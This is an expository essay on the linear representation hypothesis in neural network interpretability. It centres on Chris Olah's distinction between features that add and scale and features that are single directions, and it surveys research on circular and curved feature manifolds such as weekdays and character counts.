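# Chris Olah on linear representations: why features that add need not be single directions

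## The two claims inside "linear representation", and the definition Olah chose

The linear representation hypothesis holds, roughly, that a neural network represents the properties of its input, such as "this text is French", in a way that follows the rules of vector arithmetic. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, build many of their tools on this hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and found that the literature does not define it consistently.

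Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, addressed one source of the confusion in a short July 2024 essay, "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", in the company's *Circuits Updates*. He argued that the usual wording conflated two claims: that each feature is a single direction, and that features add and scale. He thought the second claim mattered more and allowed features to have several dimensions.

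### Vectors, features and the tools that use them

At each layer, a neural network holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each position in the input. In a language model, each position is a word or fragment of a word. The list has 768 entries in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and thousands in larger models. Geometrically, it is an arrow from zero to a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

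A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. This definition is loose, but no tighter one is universally accepted. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Olah co-authored, made the hypothesis popular under its present name. It considers three definitions of a feature. Counting every function of the input is too broad, because that includes cat-plus-car, which seems to be a mixture of the features "cat" and "car". Counting only properties that humans understand is too narrow, since a protein-folding network might detect a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. The paper tentatively settles on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

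The idea that features are directions goes back at least to word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to single words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen". They tested the method on 8,000 grammatical analogies of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?", answering with the word nearest to the computed point. Their best vectors got 39.6% right, where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. So the regularity is real but patchy, and it depends on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger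 one.

A space of n dimensions can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number it can fit that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network uses this extra room to store more features than it has dimensions. In one of their toy networks, five features share a plane by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. A network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

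Superposition also makes features hard to find, because none of the activation vector's coordinates has to mean anything on its own. Researchers have three common ways to look for features or test them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the dictionary entries as candidate features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called these autoencoders a valuable tool.

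A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, fitted on labelled examples to predict a property the researcher has chosen. The choice of property can greatly affect the probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for "black piece or white piece" on a given square reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%.

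In steering, by contrast, the researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model is running and observes what changes. In the best-known case, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's output drifted towards the bridge. Probes and steering vectors are both stored as lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that they are different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement in the activation space, while a probe is a measurement on that space, and they follow different rules when the coordinates change.

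### One formula, two claims

Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear "if features correspond to directions in activation space", and then spelled this out. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ. When several features are active with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Only the step from the features to the vector has to be linear, so the features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated. Deciding whether a text is French, for example, takes a good deal of nonlinear computation, which the formula doesn't describe. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to represent features linearly because most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

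The formula combines two claims. The first is that each feature has one fixed direction, Wᵢ, and only its strength varies. The second is that the contributions of different features add up, each growing in proportion to that feature's strength.

Neither claim implies the other. A network could represent "French" with one direction and "formal" with another, yet represent formal French with a third vector unrelated to their sum. Each feature would then be one-dimensional, but the features would not add. Conversely, a network could place the days of the week around a circle, so that no single direction stood for "day of the week", while the day's vector still added to the vectors for everything else in the text. Under the 2022 formula, this second network would count as nonlinear, even though every contribution in it adds and scales as the formula requires.

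The 2022 paper referred readers to an appendix on such cases, headed "What about Multidimensional Features?", but the appendix was never published. Olah acknowledged this in 2024 and called the discussion "very overdue". The immediate prompt was *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported finding circles of weekdays and months in language models.

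### Addition and scaling

Olah's revised definition drops the fixed direction and keeps two conditions.

The first claim is composition as addition, meaning that the network represents features that are present together by the sum of their vectors. For an informal French text, the activation vector contains a vector for "French" plus one for "informal".

The other claim is that intensity is represented by scaling, so a stronger or more certain feature gets a longer vector in the same direction. If a text might refer to Monday, the network should hold a shorter version of the vector it would use for an explicit mention. This claim places little constraint on features that are only ever on or off, because they have no intermediate intensities.

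The definition needs more than "features add", because addition alone would include representations that nobody would want to call linear. Suppose the vector for a doubtful Monday pointed in a quite different direction from the vector for a definite Monday, and both could be added to the vector for "informal style". Composition would hold, but a probe fitted on definite Mondays could still miss the doubtful ones, and lengthening the doubtful vector would never turn it into the definite one.

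A sum of features captures which features are present but not how they relate to one another. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates this with a duck and a capybara. If a network only adds up the features of a scene, a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck produce the same vector. A network that tells the two scenes apart must represent something beyond the separate animals and the perching.

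Olah states the conditions in words only. In notation that is not Olah's, they amount to

h = b + r₁φ₁(z₁) + r₂φ₂(z₂) + …

Here b is a constant offset, included because the zero point need not be at the origin. The nonnegative number rᵢ is the intensity of feature i, and zᵢ is the feature's value, such as the day of the week. φᵢ(zᵢ) is a unit vector whose direction depends on that value. The plus signs express composition as addition, and the factor rᵢ expresses intensity as scaling. If φᵢ gives the same vector for every value, feature i has one fixed direction. If this is true of every feature and b is zero, the formula reduces to the 2022 one.

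The formula still limits what the direction φᵢ can depend on. It can vary with the feature's own value, but not with the intensity, because scaling would then fail, or with the other features present, because addition would then fail.

A small example in three dimensions shows the parts at work. Put the seven days on a circle in the plane of the first two coordinates, at angles of 360k/7 degrees, with k = 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on. Give "French" the third axis, and set b to zero. Tuesday then sits at 51.4 degrees, and its unit vector is (0.62, 0.78, 0). A French text that mentions Tuesday, with the day at intensity 2 and French at intensity 3, has the activation vector

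2 × (0.62, 0.78, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.25, 1.56, 3),

where the rounding comes last. Now make the reference to Tuesday half as certain. The day's intensity drops to 1 and the vector becomes (0.62, 0.78, 3). The day still points at 51.4 degrees and French has not moved. If the text instead mentions Wednesday at the original intensity, the vector is (−0.45, 1.95, 3): the day's part keeps its length of 2 and swings round to 102.9 degrees. Certainty changes the length and meaning changes the angle. "French" is a one-dimensional feature here and "day of the week" is a two-dimensional one, and both satisfy Olah's conditions.

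Olah considered also requiring that a linear function be able to recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise. He left this condition out because he was unsure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition. The weekday circle shows that it would make the definition stricter. The third coordinate always gives the intensity of French, but no weighted sum of the first two gives the intensity of "some day of the week". The seven unit vectors for the days add up to zero, so any weighted sum that is positive for some days is negative for others. Even a probe aimed at Tuesday alone, which correctly returns 2 for Tuesday at intensity 2, returns 1.25 for Monday or Wednesday at the same intensity.

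### Why linearity outranks one-dimensionality

Olah calls mathematical linearity the "much deeper" property of the two because interpretability research depends on it more. Most of that work can adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions, and some of it might even get easier. But if features do not add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board", and researchers would have to reconsider questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights.

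A neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. If the activation vector is itself a sum of feature vectors, the neuron's input splits into one contribution per feature. For a feature with a single direction, one number describes how strongly a unit of that feature excites or inhibits the neuron, whatever else the text contains. The weekday circle needs a short table, with one number for each day. A neuron that reads only the first coordinate gets 1 from a unit of Monday, 0.62 from Tuesday and −0.22 from Wednesday, and nothing from French. These numbers also stay the same whatever else the text contains. But if "Tuesday" had one vector in French texts and an unrelated one in English texts, its effect on the neuron would depend on the language of the text, and a researcher could no longer describe the weights one feature at a time.

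Elhage and colleagues had already sketched a code that is not linear at all. It packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t by rounding Zx down to a whole number, adding y and dividing by Z. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52 give t = 0.352. The first decimal place holds a coarse copy of x and the rest holds y. Doubling t gives 0.704, which decodes to an x of about 0.7 and a y of 0.04, so scaling roughly doubles one feature and nearly erases the other. Elhage and colleagues thought that networks were unlikely to use such codes widely, because they are probably hard to learn and because a network would have to decode them before its mostly linear operations could use the values.

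Olah also argues that the existing evidence from probes and steering still supports linear representation when features have more than one dimension. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, such as Tuesday, and Tuesday at every intensity lies along one ray from zero even though "day of the week" as a whole does not. On this reading, a successful probe or steering vector is evidence that features behave linearly, but not that they are one-dimensional. The argument seems right, though it also means that a large body of work provides less evidence about the dimension of features than researchers' usual talk of "the direction for X" suggests.

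Olah's argument does not rest on new experiments. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes in that collection like a colleague's thoughts "at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper", and Olah was "not at all confident" that any of the definitions would last. He recommends Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a book about how mathematicians revise definitions in response to counterexamples. Other researchers have since taken up the distinction. Yao and colleagues cite Olah for the point that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) describe both readings and report that there is still no consensus on which one is the hypothesis.

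## The geometry that addition and scaling impose on a feature

Olah's two conditions let a feature have many values but restrict where those values can lie in activation space, and scaling restricts them more than addition does.

### Scaling gives every value a ray

As a value such as Tuesday grows in intensity, the tip of its vector moves along a half-line from zero, which Olah calls a ray in the essay for Anthropic. Every point on a feature manifold, the curve or surface formed by the feature's values, has its own ray. If all the values lose intensity together, the manifold shrinks along the rays to a single point, so the rays together form a cone with its tip at zero, or at the offset b if there is one. The weekday circle is centred on zero, so its cone is flat and fills the plane.

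Different values of a feature must point in different directions, because the length of the vector represents intensity. Suppose a network stored the length of a film as a distance from zero along one line, with one hour at distance 1 and two hours at distance 2. A definite one-hour film and a half-certain two-hour film would then have the same vector.

A straight line can still work if it misses zero, because each of its points then lies in a different direction. But the directions get closer together further along the line. If the line passes zero at a distance of 1, the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 units from its closest point to zero sit at angles of 0, 45, 63 and 72 degrees, and no point reaches 90. A network that tells values apart by angle can therefore fit only a limited number of them on a line.

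### Addition and the problem of reading the parts back

Any two vectors can be added, so composition as addition restricts the geometry only if later layers need to separate the parts of the sum. Olah first writes that a feature's manifold must be orthogonal, or almost orthogonal, to other features. He weakens this in a footnote, where he says that near-orthogonality is sufficient and that the necessary condition is "somewhat more complicated". He does not state that condition in the essay.

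*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows why near-orthogonality is not necessary. Garg and colleagues work with features that have one direction each and distinguish two properties. Under linear representation, the activation vector is a sum of feature vectors. Under linear accessibility, a linear probe can recover each feature's strength from that sum, up to a small error. Each feature therefore has two vectors, one that the network adds and one that the probe uses to read the feature's strength.

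Their example uses the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), which are only 53 degrees apart. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 has the activation vector (2.6, 0.8). A probe along the "cat" vector returns 2.6, which is 0.6 too high because the "happy" vector also has a component in that direction. The probe (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to "happy" and returns exactly 2. Similarly, (0, 1.25) is orthogonal to "cat" and returns exactly 1. Each probe needs to be orthogonal to the other features' vectors, but those vectors need not be orthogonal to one another.

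The drawback of this freedom is that both probes have length 1.25 and would magnify noise by that factor. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the feature vectors point in nearly the same direction and the probes still work. They also prove that if all the vectors and probes have lengths close to 1, the features must be nearly orthogonal and each probe must point along its own feature. So it is reasonable to expect nearly orthogonal features in a network with short vectors, even though addition does not require them.

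The distinction bears on a third condition that Olah considered but left out, that a feature's intensity be "almost linearly readable". He notes that for well-separated one-dimensional features, this follows from the other two. Garg and colleagues show how many dimensions the separation requires. If at most k of m features are active at once, a probe for one feature picks up interference from each active one, so to keep the total error below ε, each contribution must stay below about ε/k. Fitting m directions this close to orthogonal takes on the order of k² log m / ε² dimensions. They also prove a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) for a fixed error, so no linear scheme can do much better. If later layers could use any decoding method, about k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading,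 but only about doubles the number needed when any decoding method is allowed.

Linear readability therefore adds a substantial requirement to the other two conditions, and Olah had good reason to keep it separate. But the theorem does not settle how to state this requirement for a feature manifold, because the vectors for neighbouring values are nearly parallel by design.

### Two values of one feature at once

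Composition as addition applies between different features, such as "Tuesday" and "French". The definition gives each feature one value at a time, so it does not cover a text that leaves open whether a meeting is on Monday or Wednesday. Adding the two days' vectors would give the wrong result on the weekday circle. Monday is (1, 0) and Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97), so their sum is (0.78, 0.97), which has length 1.25 and points at 51.4 degrees, the direction of Tuesday. "Monday or Wednesday" would therefore look like Tuesday at a higher intensity than usual.

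A calculation that Olah does not give illustrates why a network might use more dimensions than a circle needs. The network could add a second circle in two further dimensions, with the days going round it twice as fast, so that Tuesday sits at 102.9 degrees and Wednesday at 205.7. The days would still form a closed loop, now in four dimensions. The sum of Monday and Wednesday would be 65 degrees from Tuesday and 62 degrees from both Monday and Wednesday. The margin is narrow, but it removes the confusion with Tuesday. With six dimensions, a network could place all seven days at equal distances from one another and make every mixture of two days easy to recognise, but the vectors would no longer show that Tuesday is closer to Monday than to Friday.

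### What probes and steering vectors find

Olah still counts earlier results from probes and steering vectors as evidence for linearity, because each probe or steering vector deals with one ray at a time. His example is an exchange about the board game Othello.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from a board game, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. After 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, while small nonlinear networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

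Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got nearly perfect accuracy from linear probes by changing the labels to "mine, yours or empty". The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Its vector switches between two directions, and no single weighted sum can distinguish black from white on both moves. The earlier probes failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour instead of whose disc it was.

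Nanda and colleagues also steered the model by adding the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped a disc's colour, the model made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The moves fit the whole altered board, so the addition must have preserved the information about the other squares. This is good evidence that features compose by addition, but much weaker evidence about their dimension, because the three states of a square could lie along a line or span a plane.

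Steering also works along a curve. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gave Meta's Llama 2-7b the names of songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and fitted a curve to the activations, with one point for each release year. Adding a year's point as a steering vector could shift the model's answer about a work's release date towards that year, though the effect varied with the year and had vanished by layer 20 of 32. The experiment treats the manifold much as Olah describes it, as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features.

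### Curves that bend more than they have to

Olah suspected that networks bend feature manifolds more than their topology requires. A loop of values fits in two dimensions, but bending it into more dimensions can separate values whose vectors would otherwise be nearly parallel. If he is right, researchers who find a clean circle in the first few principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) should not dismiss the remaining components as noise.

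Modell gives one reason why extra bends would be useful, which is that the shape of a manifold determines what a linear probe can read from it. If release years lay on a straight line, every weighted sum of the coordinates would rise or fall steadily with the year, so none could peak in the 1980s, whereas some can if the years lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions. The curve in Llama 2-7b bends enough for linear functions to approximately separate the decades.

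The most detailed test of the conjecture is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025), by a team at Anthropic that included Olah. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives fragments of words, with no indication of how many characters each contains. It must infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit.

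Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. In the first three the curve looks like a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complicated way. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, but this only shows that the count increases along some direction, not that the feature is one-dimensional.

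A learned dictionary, like those sparse autoencoders produce, breaks this curve into ten features. One is active at roughly 35–55 characters, another at 45–65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three are active at a time, and interpolating between them reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the dictionary vectors. Viewed only through the dictionary, one continuous quantity would look like ten separate features.

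The model uses this six-dimensional space. When Gurnee and colleagues erased it, predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they also subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. The edit still worked when they restricted it to the six dimensions.

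These edits move the activation along the curve, so they test the angular part of Olah's account. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of the vector within this space as the model's confidence in its count, but they say they did not study how the model handles uncertainty. The character count is therefore good evidence that a feature can be curved, but only weak evidence that scaling a feature changes its intensity.

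### Where the ripples come from

The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts somewhat further apart point in partly opposite directions, and at even greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing".

Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples with a toy model. Suppose a network must represent 150 vectors around a loop, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. In five dimensions, the best approximation keeps neighbours similar, but the other similarities oscillate around zero and the loop ripples. The second circle in the weekday example is a ripple of this kind. They call such curves optimal, which is true if the network is optimized for the similarity pattern they assume.

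They also explain why a single ray would be a poor way to count to 150.

- **Range.** On a ray, adjacent counts need a minimum gap to stand out from the noise. With 150 equal gaps, the vector for the highest count would be far longer than the one for the lowest. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths.
- **Normalisation.** The network repeatedly rescales its activation vectors to a standard size, which removes much of the information in their length. What remains is mostly the angle, and points on a straight line can cover at most 180 degrees.
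- **Comparison.** The model has to notice when the count is approaching the line width. If both were single numbers, an attention head, the component that compares positions in the text, could only multiply them, and the product would grow steadily without marking any threshold. With curves, the head can rotate one onto the other with a small offset, so that the match is strongest just before the line is full.

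Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this rotation. Several heads with different offsets work together, since one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Because their vectors are nearly orthogonal and add, a flat boundary through the sums separates the words that fit from those that do not, so the two quantities can be compared in a single linear step.

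*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation, which traces ripples in general to the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that simple word embeddings trained on such statistics will place the months on a combination of circles. The lowest frequency gives the main loop, and higher frequencies give the ripples. Historical years, which do not wrap around, form a rippled open curve for the same reason. The same shapes appear in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives a sphere for the positions of stars and other celestial objects.

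Word embeddings do no counting and have no attention heads, so the need to compute with a curve cannot fully explain the curves for months and years. I would give the functional account more weight for character counts, because the model has to construct the count from the text and cannot get it just from which words appear together. Both accounts could be true, since ripples could arise from the data and then be useful.

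### Counting curves in other models

Researchers have found similar curves in models other than Claude. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, repeated the line-breaking analysis on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe predicts the character count less well there, with an R² of 0.86 at best. The average vectors again form a helix, and three dimensions account for 96.8% of their variance. Erasing those dimensions sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors, while erasing three random ones had almost no effect. Todd and colleagues also cite Sinii and Balagansky, who found counting helices in other open models. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, report the same geometric pattern in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which uses it to track how many tokens remain before a target, for instance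 when writing a sentence of exactly twelve words.

One result from Todd and colleagues supports Olah's warning about tidy projections. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where to break lines. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activations recovered much of the gain, so the clean helix evidently leaves out something the model needs.

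Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined two of Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. One dimension holds more than 90% of the variance between the average vectors for the column of a table, while the indentation of code needs two or three. Table column has only nine values and indentation six, so they may not need the extra bends that a count to 150 does. Bracket depth is also one-dimensional, but in the Gemma model that they plot, depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical directions and only depth 0 stands apart. That looks more like a feature for being inside brackets than like a count. The size of a number, in powers of ten, also has just nine values, but they spread over four or five dimensions in no clear order. Bassi and Tomar tested what probes can read from these spaces, but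 not whether the models' output depends on them.

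## Weekday circles, and when several directions are one feature

The examples so far used an idealised weekday circle. A paper on real circles prompted Olah's essay. Engels and colleagues first released the paper in May 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and published a revised version under its present title in 2025. They define when several dimensions count as a single feature, search two models for examples, and test whether models use the circles.

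### Irreducible features

Their formula for the activation vector is

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each fᵢ is a short list of numbers that gives the feature's value, and the matrix Vᵢ places that value in activation space. "French" needs one number and a matrix with one column, while a weekday on a circle needs two numbers and a matrix with two columns. The subspaces for different features must be nearly orthogonal. The formula includes Olah's composition as addition but not his intensity as scaling, because the values of fᵢ can form any cloud of points. The formula would allow a network to store film lengths as distances from zero along one line, which Olah's second condition rules out.

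The formula does not determine how many features there are. One could separate the two columns for weekdays and call them two one-dimensional features that always occur together. Engels and colleagues therefore add a statistical criterion. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- **Separable.** The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
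- **Mixture.** The parts never occur together. Formally, the distribution is a sum of non-overlapping pieces, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A circle with points spread evenly around it is irreducible because, however it is rotated, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

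Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the least information that one part of the feature gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

This relaxation matters for weekdays because seven exact points on a circle would fail the strict definition. The line through Monday and Tuesday would contain two sevenths of the distribution, and the other five days would lie off it, so the feature would be a mixture. Seven rays from the centre would also fail, since each ray lies on its own line. Under the strict definition, "day of the week" is therefore irreducible only if activations also fill the space between the days.

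### The search for circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that span several directions. When activations lie on a circle, a large enough autoencoder tends to spread many dictionary vectors around it, each active on a short arc, because this keeps the number of active entries low. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so the researchers clustered the dictionary vectors by direction, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the resulting clouds of points.

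In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters. In three of these, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, respectively, appeared in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores. The weekday cluster had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. The mixture index means that nearly half of the points fit in one narrow band, so the cluster is far from a perfect circle, though it stands out compared with the others. The same method found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model from the French company Mistral.

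The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first acted as an intensity direction, with the circle's radius growing along it, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the overall shape is "perhaps best thought of as a cone". Olah's scaling condition predicts a cone. Unlike the flat weekday circle, this cone also has a weighted sum that gives the intensity of "some day of the week", namely the position along its axis.

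However, the method could have produced the cone. A sparse autoencoder multiplies its dictionary vectors only by nonnegative numbers, and the nonnegative combinations of similar vectors form a cone. Engels and colleagues saw the cone in such combinations, and they did not test whether position along its axis tracks the model's certainty.

Engels and colleagues found few interpretable cases. According to the first version of their paper, they looked through about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 of some 2,700 in Mistral, where only the days and months were clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their clustering misses them, but they had some reason to expect few. The number of nearly orthogonal subspaces they could guarantee still grows exponentially with the size of the activation space, but the exponent shrinks with the square of the subspaces'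 dimension, so they inferred that models would use extra dimensions only for concepts that need them.

A later search with a different tool found more. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that most of the units learned from one layer of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 had very few dimensions, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. But when training did not include a penalty that favoured sparse solutions, most units used every dimension available.

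### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them which day is two days from Monday, which month is four months from January, and similar questions. Seven days and seven durations give 49 weekday problems, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144 month problems.

| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
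| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe to find the circle in the activations for the starting day. They then replaced the starting day's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. In layer 5 of Mistral, they also tried positions throughout the plane, from the centre out to twice the normal radius. The answer followed the angle, which fits Olah's view that direction carries the meaning. The experiment provides little evidence about whether features combine by addition, because the edit averaged out the rest of the vector.

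The interventions show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. Engels and colleagues could not find a small set of neurons that performed the rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. The two findings are compatible, since a model could read "Monday" from a circle, convert it to a number and add in base 10.

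### Continuity

In his essay for Anthropic, Olah asks what makes something a multidimensional feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. He thinks any multidimensional feature can probably be described as such a collection, so the question is which description is more natural. He suggests using continuity to decide. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single continuous feature.

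This criterion and the statistical one can give different answers. A map of places is continuous, since every point between two cities is also a place, but Engels and colleagues would call it two features if latitude and longitude were independent. Whether they count one feature or two also depends on the text they sample. For the same network, latitude and longitude could be independent in one collection of documents and correlated in another. They considered a definition based on whether the parts of a representation can function separately, but it requires choosing a task in advance, so it cannot be used in an open-ended search.

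The published version includes a test of continuity. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" onto the plane of the weekday circle. Early times shifted the point towards the previous day and late times towards the next. The first version, from May 2024, has no such test, and the published one cites Olah's essay, so the researchers may have added the test in response. The first version does include the related observation that, in Mistral, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

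Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the time-of-day test and reached a different conclusion. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences combining 22 clock times with each of the seven days. The shifts were in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane.

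They also steered the model just before it named an hour, for instance after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along the separate direction from "early" to "late" changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore seems to represent "late on Monday" mostly through composition as addition, adding a "late" feature to a "Monday" feature, rather than as a point between Monday and Tuesday.

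Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed close to one day's ray and moved inwards as the stated odds became more even. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at a constant pace in layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the representation behaves like seven discrete states that happen to form a circle.

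For time of day, this is stronger evidence than the original test, because it includes controls and measures the effect on the model's output. It does not show that the gaps are empty, because their search of natural text covered only passages ending in the name of a day and so could not have found "weekend". They also point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, and that colours or other continuous quantities might behave differently.

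The result also bears on Olah's remark that the rays of a feature manifold are not "privileged". A continuous circle has infinitely many rays, and nothing marks out one of them as the proper feature. When Engels and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with ten dictionary vectors on an artificial circle, the vectors spread out around it, with no natural positions to settle in. The ten features that divide up Claude's character count are also one of many ways to cover the same curve, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the discrete and continuous descriptions as sometimes equivalent. But in Llama's weekday circle, seven rays stand out, because the model is least sensitive to small changes near them. By Olah's criterion, and by the strict form of Engels and colleagues' definition, that favours seven one-dimensional features.

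### A circle made of twelve separate features

Prieto and colleagues show that separate features can form a circle when their activity is correlated. They represented each Wikipedia passage as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words it contains. They trained an autoencoder to compress each list, in one case to 1,000 numbers, and reconstruct it. The months enter as twelve separate words, several of which can occur in the same passage. The network represents each month with a single direction, but the twelve directions form a circle in calendar order.

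As with word embeddings, the circle arises because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones, and a compressed network can use such patterns to save space. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, whereas in the usual picture of superposition interference is only noise. When they gave the network more room, the month vectors became nearly orthogonal and the circle disappeared.

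So a circle in a plot does not prove that a network has a multidimensional feature. The interventions on Mistral and Llama do not prove it either, because moving the activation around the plane would also change which of several separate features was most active. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes a similar case using twelve month-related features in a sparse autoencoder. It argues that geometric structure can come from how strongly such features are active together, even if one ignores their directions. But a continuous circle covered by twelve overlapping features would produce the same pattern.

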